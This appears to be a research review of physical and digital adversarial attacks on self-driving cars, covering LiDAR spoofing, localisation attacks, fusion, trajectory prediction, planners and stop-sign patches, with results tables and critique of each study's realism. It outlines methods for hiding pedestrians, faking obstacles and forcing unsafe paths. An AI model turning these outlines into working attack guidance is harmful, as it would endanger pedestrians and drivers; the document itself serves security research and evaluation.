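Until 2025, no published spoofing test had used a target moving faster than about 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues) reports attacks on a car driving at up to 60 km/h on a private road, using a roadside device that tracked the car from 110 metres away. The aim was to hide a pedestrian standing near the device. The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two newer LiDARs, each with a different object detector.

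| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: detected without attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | Hesai AT128: detected without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Livox results are strong evidence. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to brake, even if it reacts instantly, so it could not stop for a pedestrian who stayed hidden until the car was closer than that.

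The team designed a more advanced attack to overcome the AT128's pulse fingerprinting. In a stationary test, it removed all the points in the targeted area, while the older attack removed at most about 20%. The driving results are harder to interpret because the detector missed about half the pedestrians between 10 and 40 metres even without an attack. At 20–30 metres, the attack's 50% success rate is about the same as the detector's ordinary miss rate. If success means only that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack had no measurable effect at that distance.

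In these high-speed runs, the pedestrian stood 2 metres outside the lane and no driving software controlled the car. In the team's tests with software in control, the car reached only 5 km/h for hiding attacks and 15 km/h for appearing attacks.

Hiding an object from a moving car also takes sustained accuracy. Sato and colleagues estimate that at least 95% of a pedestrian's LiDAR points have to disappear to fool the detector completely, and the attacker has to keep this up as the car approaches. An attack that makes a fake object appear may need only a few frames to cause hard braking. The team injected a fake wall of about 1,000 points some 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, though the car used an older LiDAR with a predictable scanning pattern.

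Attackers can also interfere with LiDAR without lasers. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference to manipulate the sensor's output. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* cites a study in which a specially shaped object on a vehicle's roof hid the whole vehicle from LiDAR perception 80% of the time. The attacker doesn't have to aim such an object, but it exploits a weakness in a particular model and may not work on another.

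### The car's own position

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In scan matching, software shifts and rotates the latest point cloud until it fits a map or an earlier scan. The car's estimated position follows from the best fit. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, explain why some places are more vulnerable than others. At each step, the software corrects its estimate by

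δT = H⁻¹b

Here b is the remaining mismatch between the point clouds, and H measures how firmly the points fix the position in each direction. On a road between two plain walls, the walls fix the car's sideways position but hardly constrain how far along the road it is. H is then small in the forward direction, and dividing by it turns a slight mismatch into a large position error. If a few objects provide most of the forward constraint, the attacker only has to hide those objects.

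In simulation, a hiding attack caused an average position error of 14 metres at locations chosen for their vulnerability, compared with 1.1 metres at random locations. The team then attacked a small ground vehicle outdoors and measured the following errors with three localisation algorithms.

| Algorithm | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
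| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

A car needs to drift only 0.29 metres on a local road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, to touch the lane line, so all of these errors are large. Appearing attacks did more damage in the simulations but less in the outdoor test, probably because the equipment could fake only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 scan lines. This is a good reason to be wary of results for the many attacks that researchers have tested only in simulation.

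The vehicle located itself by LiDAR alone, which made the attack easier. The team had also limited the sensor's range to 50 metres, leaving fewer landmarks to match. Nagata and colleagues suggested adding an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation and which a laser can't affect. Their next paper, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), showed that this isn't enough by itself. They attacked three algorithms, two of which combine LiDAR with inertial data, in places with plenty of landmarks.

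The new attack moves the fake wall, which stayed still in the earlier attack. Scan-matching software ignores points that move more than a certain distance between scans, so the attacker moves the wall slightly less than that each time, and the errors accumulate. In simulations, the share of attacks that caused an error of at least 3 metres rose from 22.8% with the still wall to 87.2% with the moving one. In an indoor test with real sensors, the share was close to 100%.

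However, the indoor test used the old VLP-16. The attack also requires a known scanning pattern, so it would probably be much weaker against a LiDAR with random timing. The paper also found that comparing the LiDAR estimate with a separate inertial one usually revealed the attack, which suggests that blending two sensors can discard evidence that they disagree.

### Radar and thermal cameras

Car radar sends out a radio wave whose frequency changes steadily and compares the echo with the wave it is currently sending. The difference in frequency depends on the echo's delay, which reveals the distance to an object, and movement adds a further shift that reveals speed. An attacker who transmits an imitation echo can create a phantom obstacle or falsify another vehicle's speed, so that the car misjudges whether that vehicle is braking. Khan and colleagues also cite studies in which radio signals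 made real vehicles disappear from the radar's view, and others that used reflective objects such as items wrapped in metal foil. Seven studies is not many for a sensor that matters most in fog and rain, when cameras and LiDAR work less well.

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off. Ordinary ink hardly changes that heat, so a printed pattern designed for a normal camera should have little effect. An attacker would have to change the pattern of heat instead, for example by covering part of an object with insulating material. The review groups target sensors into camera, LiDAR, radar and GPS, so it gives no separate measurements for thermal cameras.

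### Attacks on sensor fusion

Fusion makes an attack harder because the sensors rely on different physics. A printed pattern doesn't delay a laser pulse, and a false laser echo doesn't paint a pedestrian into the camera's picture. How much this helps depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose that an attack on the camera works half the time, and a separate attack on the LiDAR also works half the time. If the two succeed independently, the attacker's chances are:

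| Rule | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 25% | 75% |
| Brake only if both report it | 75% | 25% |

The cautious rule protects pedestrians but makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car with a phantom obstacle. Real systems combine confidence scores or learned features instead of counting votes, but the same trade-off applies.

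Adding more sensors of the same type may protect a car less than expected. Sato and colleagues point out that LiDARs interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so each part of a car's surroundings is probably covered by only one of them. An attacker could then hide an object by attacking just one of a car's several LiDARs.

Some attacks on sensor fusion also need to target only one sensor. Khan and colleagues describe a 2022 study of "frustum attacks", which exploit the fact that cameras measure distance poorly. A box around a car in the camera image corresponds to a long wedge of space, called a frustum, that widens away from the camera. If an attacker adds fake LiDAR points elsewhere in that wedge, they still line up with the box, so a check that the two sensors agree may accept the wrong distance. A 2024 study used physical objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar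 at once. With such objects, an attacker doesn't need to coordinate several transmitters, because each sensor measures the same object in the same place.

Khan and colleagues also simulated their own coordinated attack by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and adding a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same position. The model reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

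This is weak evidence that fusion itself is vulnerable. The fake data closely resembled data from a real pedestrian, so almost any working detector should have detected a pedestrian. The test also used PointPillars, which the review elsewhere lists among detectors that use only LiDAR data, so it is unclear whether the camera image affected the result.

Producing such signals on a road would be the hard part, and the review acknowledges that its simulation skips this step. The attacker would need a clear line of sight to both sensors and would have to time the two false signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. At 60 km/h, a car travels 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds, more than the width of a pedestrian.

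## Can an attacker corrupt the car's forecast of traffic or its planned path?

After a self-driving car detects nearby vehicles and pedestrians, a trajectory prediction model uses their recent positions, often with a map of the lanes, to predict where they will be over the next few seconds. An attacker can target this forecast or the planner that relies on it, and some of these attacks work even when the car's perception is accurate.

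Researchers score a forecast with two distances. Write pₜ for the predicted position at step t, sₜ for the position the road user actually reaches, and T for the number of steps. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ − sₜ‖

FDE = ‖p_T − s_T‖

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and a model makes the forecast below. Positions are in metres forward and metres to the left.

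| Time | True position | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 m |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (20, 2) | 2 m |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (27, 4) | 5 m |

The ADE is (1 + 2 + 5)/3 ≈ 2.7 metres and the FDE is 5 metres. Neither number shows the direction of the error. A self-driving car in the next lane to the left might brake for this forecast, while one in the next lane to the right could ignore it. An attacker therefore cares more about the average shift in a chosen direction, which here is (1 + 2 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.3 metres to the left. City lanes are usually less than 4 metres wide, so a shift of 2 metres can make a car appear to be leaving its lane.

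### Driving a misleading path

An attacker can corrupt a self-driving car's forecast by driving near it along a slightly odd path designed to make its model predict wrongly. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues started this line of research by demonstrating the attack in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022. The attacker doesn't touch the self-driving car's sensors or software, and the car records the attacker's movements accurately. Their white-box attack used gradients, and their black-box attack used trial-and-error search. The gradient-based attack produced unrealistic paths, so Cao and colleagues altered the attacking car's controls instead and calculated the path from those.

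*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box attack whose only feedback is whether each trial path fooled the model. The search starts from a random path that fools the model. It then alternates between sidesteps, which change the path's shape but keep it about as far from the normal path, and steps back towards the normal path. It keeps a step only if the new path still fools the model. In one example, the deviation from the normal path fell from 9.48 metres to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007.

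The team tested the attack on recorded drives from two public datasets, nuScenes and Apolloscape, with 100 scenarios from each. In nuScenes, the models use four past positions, half a second apart, to forecast the next twelve. In Apolloscape, they use six to forecast the next six. The last column of the table, which comes from a separate test, shows how often the attack created a false manoeuvre, such as a lane change, using a path that a real car could drive.

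| Model | Dataset | Normal ADE | ADE under attack | Deviation of attacker's path | False manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip++ | nuScenes | 4.34 m | 8.27 m | 0.21 m | 81% |
| Grip++ | Apolloscape | 1.66 m | 4.68 m | 0.29 m | 76% |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 3.84 m | 8.15 m | 0.12 m | 78% |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 1.00 m | 4.23 m | 0.36 m | 80% |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 1.99 m | 4.05 m | 0.45 m | 41% |

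The attack multiplied the average error by 1.9 to 4.2, but these multiples partly depend on the target errors the researchers chose, which were 7.5 metres for nuScenes and 3.5 metres for Apolloscape. They searched for the smallest deviation that would reach the target, so the errors under attack in the first four rows are slightly above it. The small deviations are more impressive, because other drivers would probably not notice a car straying by 12 to 45 centimetres.

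Giving Trajectron++ a map roughly halved the rate of false manoeuvres. With a map, it was about as accurate under attack as the models without one were in normal conditions. The map shows where cars can go, which probably makes the model less sensitive to small wobbles in a car's path.

This attack would be hard to use on a real road. The search requires checking whether each trial path fooled the model, but an attacker can't see a passing car's forecasts or repeat the same two seconds of driving 1,000 times. The attacker would instead need a copy of the model, or a substitute similar enough for the attack to transfer, and Li and colleagues did not test transfer. They also edited recorded positions instead of driving the paths. A real driver would have to follow the designed path to within a few centimetres, and the victim's sensors would add further errors.

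The attacker also has to keep misleading the model from frame to frame. The model makes a new forecast with every frame, dropping the oldest position from the history and adding a new one, so a wobble that misleads it in one frame sits in a different part of the history in the next. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, reports that the 2022 study found it much harder to sustain an error over six frames than to cause it in one. The survey and the 2022 study have the same lead author, who has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

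The survey also notes that real driving software doesn't rely on a neural predictor alone. Baidu's Apollo relies mainly on the lanes unless another road user is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Only then does it use the kind of predictor that the 2022 study attacked. Apollo also smooths each track before making a forecast, which can remove much of a wobble. If a car's recorded positions alternate between 0.3 metres left and 0.3 metres right of its true line, averaging every three consecutive positions cuts the deviation to 0.1 metres. Smoothing would remove less of a slow drift to one side, so an attacker who knew about the smoothing could use a drift instead.

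These safeguards are a good reason not to apply attack success rates from a model tested on its own to Apollo, but they are weaker evidence about other cars. Waymo, for instance, uses a trained decoder to forecast other road users' behaviour. Even Apollo switches to its neural predictor in places without clear lane markings, including many junctions, where a wrong forecast is especially dangerous.

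### Falsifying another car's movements

The second route is to change what the victim records, using the attacks on sensors described earlier, so nobody has to drive a carefully designed path. A small error in perception can then become a large error in the forecast. Suppose an attack shifts the detected position of a parked car by another 10 centimetres in each frame, at 10 frames a second. The parked car appears to be moving at 1 metre per second, and a model that extends this movement will predict that it moves 3 metres in the next three seconds, perhaps into the victim's lane.

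Jia and colleagues used this principle to attack tracking, shifting the detections consistently for a few frames so that the tracker followed a false path. Lou and colleagues then carried out what Zhang, Luo and colleagues call the first physical demonstration of an attack on prediction. They placed objects around a parked car to disturb how a self-driving car's LiDAR detected it, which led to a false forecast and made the self-driving car brake hard unnecessarily.

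According to the survey, Apollo would probably not make this mistake because it may switch off prediction for an object that isn't moving fast enough. That protects against the parked-car attack but not against a false shift in the track of a car that is already moving.

Prediction could also help an attacker who wants to create a phantom vehicle. According to the survey, faking an object less than 5 metres from a modern LiDAR is difficult. But a phantom farther away could still cause hard braking if it appeared to be moving towards the car's path. The attacker would then face the added difficulty of keeping the false movement consistent over many frames.

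### Making a planner stop for harmless objects

A planner can also fail when the perception and the forecasts are correct. Wan and colleagues searched systematically for situations where an ordinary object makes a planner brake or detour unnecessarily. Deliberately triggering this behavior is a denial-of-service attack, because it keeps the car from driving normally.

An attacker can stop a car by placing objects beside its lane, because the planner keeps a safety margin around them. Suppose a car 2 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side. If the planner requires 0.8 metres of clearance from any object, a cardboard box just outside the lane is too close. The car has to move over, and if there is a second box on the other side, it has to stop. A human driver would slow down a little and carry on.

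Training the perception models to resist adversarial examples would not help, since the box is real and the car has detected it correctly. Engineers could reduce the margin, but that would also reduce it for a pedestrian standing at the kerb. It would be better to let the planner pass harmless objects more closely at low speed, though this makes the car depend more on classifying them correctly.

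Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that these attacks depend heavily on the map, the traffic rules and the planner's rules, so a box that stops one system may not affect another. They also suggest that an attacker could fake the object with a sensor attack instead of placing a real one. A fake object off the road may be easier to create than one directly ahead, and it leaves nothing physical for the police to find.

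### Choosing the wrong path from a list

End-to-end driving models don't have a separate planner of this kind, but many of them choose between candidate paths. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked that step with a method named DERAIL. They tested it on DiffusionDrive, which adjusts a small set of typical paths to the scene, and on three versions of GTRS, which choose from fixed lists of 4,096 to 16,384 paths. All four models turn the camera images into a bird's-eye map of features, use those features to score each candidate path, and return the path with the highest score without checking it against a separate safety rule.

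Suppose the best safe path has a score of 5.0 and an unsafe one has 4.8. If an attacker lowers the first score by a little over 0.1 and raises the second by the same amount, the car switches to the unsafe path. In a model that outputs a single path directly, a small change in the features would usually bend the path only slightly.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument. Let m be the gap between the two scores, ΔZ the change in the features, and L a constant such that no score can move by more than L‖ΔZ‖. The gap can then shrink by at most 2L‖ΔZ‖, so a change smaller than m/(2L) can't switch the paths. A larger change may or may not switch them, but the paper wrongly concludes that it always will. The case against these planners therefore depends on the experiments.

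To find the right pixel changes, the attacker needs a gradient. Picking the highest score doesn't provide a useful one, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same. DERAIL replaces the choice with an average of all the candidate paths, weighted towards those with high scores:

τ̂ = Σᵥ wᵥ τᵥ, where wᵥ = exp(βℓᵥ) / Σⱼ exp(βℓⱼ)

Here τᵥ is a candidate path, ℓᵥ is its score, and a larger β brings the average closer to the winning path. The attacker changes the image to push this average towards three dangerous behaviours: driving forward fast without steering around anything, moving sideways towards the edge of the road, and changing speed abruptly. At test time, the planner picks its path as usual.

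The team ran two white-box tests on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. In the first, they changed each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 steps out of 255. In the second, they pasted a patch onto the image of a vehicle 5 to 10 metres ahead. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the chosen path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

| Planner | Pixel test: no attack | Pixel test: attack | Patch test: no patch | Patch test: random patch | Patch test: attack patch |
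|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Bouzidi and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for the pixel attack, but they count any drop in the planner's overall score as a success. Random patches succeeded 42% to 55% of the time by that standard, so the collision rates are much more useful.

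The pixel results show that the scoring step is fragile, but an attacker would need the model's parameters and control of the camera feed to exploit this. A patch is more practical, but it caused far fewer collisions than the pixel changes on all four planners. The patch figures are probably still too high, because the team optimised each patch on the scenes of one drive and tested it on the same scenes. They also added the patches digitally, so the patches did not have to withstand printing or changing light.

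An attack designed on one planner had almost no effect on a planner from a different family, and only a modest effect between planners in the GTRS family. Keeping its model secret therefore gives a carmaker some protection from this attack, until someone designs a version that transfers better.

The paper recommends considering a separate safety check on the chosen path. Two of the GTRS versions already predict collisions as part of their scores, but they base those predictions on the same corrupted features they use for everything else. GTRS-Aug, one of the two, still chose a path that led to a collision in 45% of scenarios.

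### Simulations in which the car reacts

NAVSIM plays out a planned path against recorded traffic, and the other road users don't respond to the car. In a closed-loop simulation, the car's action changes its next camera images, so the car can recover from one bad decision or drift into a situation it handles even worse.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop runs in the CARLA simulator on a single 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. The attacks targeted only the cameras, and the attacker could not query either model. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

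| Frames blurred | Transfuser's driving score | Interfuser's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every camera frame blurred, Transfuser completed 65% of the route and collected penalties equivalent to about 12 collisions with other vehicles. Its LiDAR was working normally, so combining the two sensors did not prevent these failures. Blurring every 11th frame, or about two frames a second, cut its score to 36, the score two such collisions would give.

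The other two attacks had more erratic effects. One added coloured stripes to imitate electromagnetic interference. With the strongest stripes, Transfuser barely moved when they appeared in every frame, scored 100 when they appeared in every 4th frame, and scored 21.6 when they appeared in every 11th. Interfuser scored 100 in several runs with stripes, higher than its score without an attack. The other attack made small pixel changes meant to create ghost objects, and its effects were similarly uneven.

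Most of these scores are exact products of the penalties, which suggests that each comes from a single run. A single collision can change such a score by 40%, so only the largest differences, such as the collapse under constant blur, are convincing. The ranking of the weaker attacks is not reliable.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the car's actions. Even without an attack, the controller made the car stop so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Denial-of-service attacks exploit this kind of caution, which makes a car harder to crash but easier to delay.

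In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) tested SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, on 10 simulated routes. They made hard-to-see changes to one frame in ten. Without the attack, SimLingo completed every route. Under attack, it completed 17% of the distance on average, with an off-road rate of 40% and an average of 1.5 collisions.

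An attack that changed the colours of the image kept the car from moving, so it completed none of its route and had no collisions. The zero route completion made this attack look even more effective, but route completion alone doesn't show whether a car is stuck or has crashed.

Zeng and colleagues' main attack uses the gradients of the target's transformer, a common type of neural network. This requires much more access than they suggest when they describe the attack as close to black-box and say the attacker only needs to know that the target contains a transformer. Image changes designed on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser 13% of the time. Changes designed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 47% of the time, but all five rival methods scored between 45% and 51% in that test. Such different methods would be unlikely to transfer equally well, so SimLingo may have been failing on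 many of those images for some other reason.

The attack is also too slow for real traffic, which can't be paused like a simulator. Each altered frame took about 6.7 seconds to compute, while a car's camera records many frames a second. The paper suggests preparing the changes in advance and printing them as patches, but the team has not tried this.

### Live data from a real car

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, moved the test to a real Audi Q8, which drove through three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Three learned driving models received live data from the car and planned its path over the next 20 steps. Their plans never reached the controls, so the experiment doesn't show how the car would have behaved if it had followed them.

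The attack in this study changed the 97 numbers that the car's software uses to summarise the scene, rather than the sensor data. These numbers describe the car's own motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users, and the attacker could change each one by up to 0.05. Without an attack, the final position in the plan was less than 0.1 metres from where the car actually went. A one-step attack raised this error to between 1.9 and 3 metres, and a ten-step attack to between 5.3 and 8 metres.

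None of the three models was consistently more robust than the others. Under the ten-step attack, the simplest had the smallest error at the first junction and the largest at the second. All three were almost equally accurate without an attack, so a carmaker could not have used this accuracy to predict how badly a model would fail at a given junction.

The limit of 0.05 allows a much larger change to some numbers than to others. For a distance in metres, it is only 5 centimetres. But if lane curvature is measured in the usual unit, one divided by the radius in metres, adding 0.05 turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the deviation may therefore be a reasonable response to false information about the road.

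An attacker who can rewrite these numbers already has access to the car's computer and may have simpler ways to cause a crash. The experiment is more useful for measuring how far a planned path can move when perception is slightly wrong. Attacks on sensors can cause errors much larger than 5 centimetres. For example, one pattern added 20 metres to the distance measured by a stereo camera. But these attacks usually affect one or two objects, and they don't let the attacker adjust all 97 numbers at once in the most harmful combination.

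## Does fooling a model make a real car behave dangerously?

Fooling a model often doesn't make the car behave dangerously. A detector can miss a stop sign in half its camera frames and the car may still stop, because the software only has to recognise the sign for long enough to brake. Researchers therefore distinguish between model-level success, where an attack makes one model give a wrong output, and system-level success, where it makes the whole system take a wrong action or decision. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for studies in which an attacker changed a vehicle's surroundings and the vehicle then broke a functional or safety requirement. They kept 21 of 9,748 search results.

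The consequences depend on the model's error. A phantom obstacle can make a car brake hard, and a hidden obstacle can lead to a collision. False lane lines or a wrong position estimate can take the car out of its lane, and a hidden sign can make it drive through a junction without stopping. One attack seldom causes all of these outcomes. When Bouzidi and colleagues added patches to the images from one recorded drive, the collision rates of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but no planner took the car off the road or drove it the wrong way.

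### Stop signs and braking distance

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best-known attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with the attack patterns, filmed them on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then gave a simulated car the same miss rates. The car had an ordinary tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and standard controllers, and it approached the sign ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

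Across five pairings of an attack with a detector, the detectors missed the altered signs about 45% of the time on average and 71% in the worst case, but the car never ran a sign.

The explanation is the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 6 metres per second squared, a car at 30 mph needs 15 metres to stop. An attacker has to keep the sign hidden until the car is closer than that, but these attacks worked best from far away. In one pairing, the detector still recognised the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had already recorded the sign by the time the car needed to brake.

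The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It averages all distances up to 45 metres, but that detector, YOLO v2, never recognised even an ordinary stop sign from beyond 20 metres. Calculated the same way from the paper's detection rates, the "success rate" for an ordinary sign, with no attack, is 66%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole system. A sign of width L at distance D covers s = fL/D pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. As a car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames it records at each size is proportional to 1/s², so most frames show a small sign. The team therefore weighted sizes by 1/s², whereas earlier designers had weighted them equally. They also optimised the pattern only for distances between where the detector first registers the sign and where braking becomes too late. The table shows how often the simulated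 car ran the sign.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Either change alone raised the violation rate by 20 to 28 percentage points, and both together raised it by about 70. The attacks worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign is easier to hide. The 10% result needed an extra adjustment to the pattern.

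The zeros in the third column depend on the car's settings. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, a stop from 35 mph takes 36 metres instead of about 20. Under the original attack on YOLO v5, the car then failed to stop at the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving system. The simulation may also understate the danger because it dropped detections at random within each distance range. Real misses probably come in longer streaks, which would make a tracker more likely to lose the sign.

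Older attacks did better against pedestrian detection. A patterned T-shirt from earlier research led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. But the comparison does not include an ordinary T-shirt, so the detector might have failed in some of those runs even without the pattern.

### Four production cars on a rooftop

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on commercially sold cars. They presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US, and anonymised them as C1 to C4. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack.

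The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world on models other than those used to design them: RP2 from 2018, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. They had to reproduce all three without the original code. They designed each attack on two substitute models, giving 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove past a sign on the roof of a car park three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

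| Function | Attacks that hid the sign | Remembered a sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, both against C2's stop-sign function, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the three original papers. One of the successful attacks was a version of RP2, which had the lowest transfer rate in those papers, at 18.9%. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and its designers had reported success against a commercial vehicle, but it failed against every car tested. A published transfer rate was therefore almost useless for predicting which attack would work on a product.

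With only three runs per combination, an attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail all three about one time in 20. Because 28 combinations failed in all 84 of their runs, it is unlikely that many of them have a true success rate that high, but one or two could.

The paper also estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the figure includes every car sold by five brands, one of which the team did not test, and treats one model as representative of its whole brand.

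### How sign memory changes the odds

While investigating the low success rate, the team discovered what they call spatial memorisation. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

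Memory makes hiding harder and appearing easier. Suppose a car has n chances to recognise a sign during its approach, and an attack fools it with probability p at each chance. A hiding attack has to work every time, but an appearing attack only has to work once. If the chances are independent, then:

hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 20, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

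A slower car gets more chances to see a sign, which matters for the rooftop test. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If it needs a full second to memorise a sign, it gets 22 chances at 5 mph and 3 at 35 mph. The 90% hiding attack would then succeed 10% of the time on the roof and 73% of the time on a road. One second was the shortest time the team tried, so the cars may need less, and a single frame might be enough. Even so, the slow driving means the 6.67% probably understates what the same attacks would do at normal speed.

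Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that researchers can calculate without a commercial car. They divide the approach into k distance ranges and measure the share of frames fᵢ that the attack fools in each one:

SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/kvt)

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/kvt)

SysHA measures hiding attacks and SysAA measures appearing attacks. The distance from which the model can normally detect the sign is d, the car's speed is v, and the time it needs to memorise a sign is t. The number of chances is d/(vt), and the exponent divides them evenly among the k ranges. The table shows how the hiding attacks score under the new measure.

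| Hiding attack | Model attacked | Frames fooled | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | The one used to design it | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | The one used to design it | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | The one used to design it | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three | Six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

SIB also has an appearing version, which fooled only about a third as many frames as the hiding version on the model used to design the attack. Its SysAA was 87.6% on that model and 64.2% on the six others, so the appearing version is more dangerous even though it fooled fewer frames. Some claimed improvements are also smaller when measured by SysAA. One refinement of an appearing attack raised the share of frames fooled by 22 percentage points, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

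Treating the outcomes as independent is a simplification, because a pattern that works at 20 metres is more likely to work at 15. If the outcomes always matched, a hiding attack and an appearing attack would both succeed with probability p, however many chances the car had. The rooftop results suggest that outcomes do tend to match, because every combination either failed all three times or succeeded all three times. The true probability for each attack therefore probably lies between p and the value given by its formula.

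Memory also explains less of the rooftop result than the paper suggests. C1 was the only car without memory, and all six attacks on it failed. The attacks defeated only C2's stop-sign recognition, which has memory. The simplest explanation for most of the failures is that the patterns did not transfer to the carmakers' models. The paper does not establish why C2 was vulnerable to two of the patterns, but suggests that its maker may have tuned the function to avoid false alarms.

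### How an error travels through the system

Signs are a simple case because the car either displays them or doesn't. To describe attacks in general, a survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, first posted in September 2025, includes a System Error Propagation Graph for each attack in the literature. The graph's nodes are the attack, the errors it causes in each part of the system, and the physical result. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to spread, so the attack stops along any path where a condition fails.

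Some conditions concern precision, or how closely the attacker can produce the intended error, and others concern continuity, or how many consecutive frames the error lasts. The survey rates continuity as medium at best if an attack fails in more than 10% of frames. Medium continuity is often enough to create a phantom object, because the tracker fills in the missing frames, but the same gap-filling makes it harder to hide a real object.

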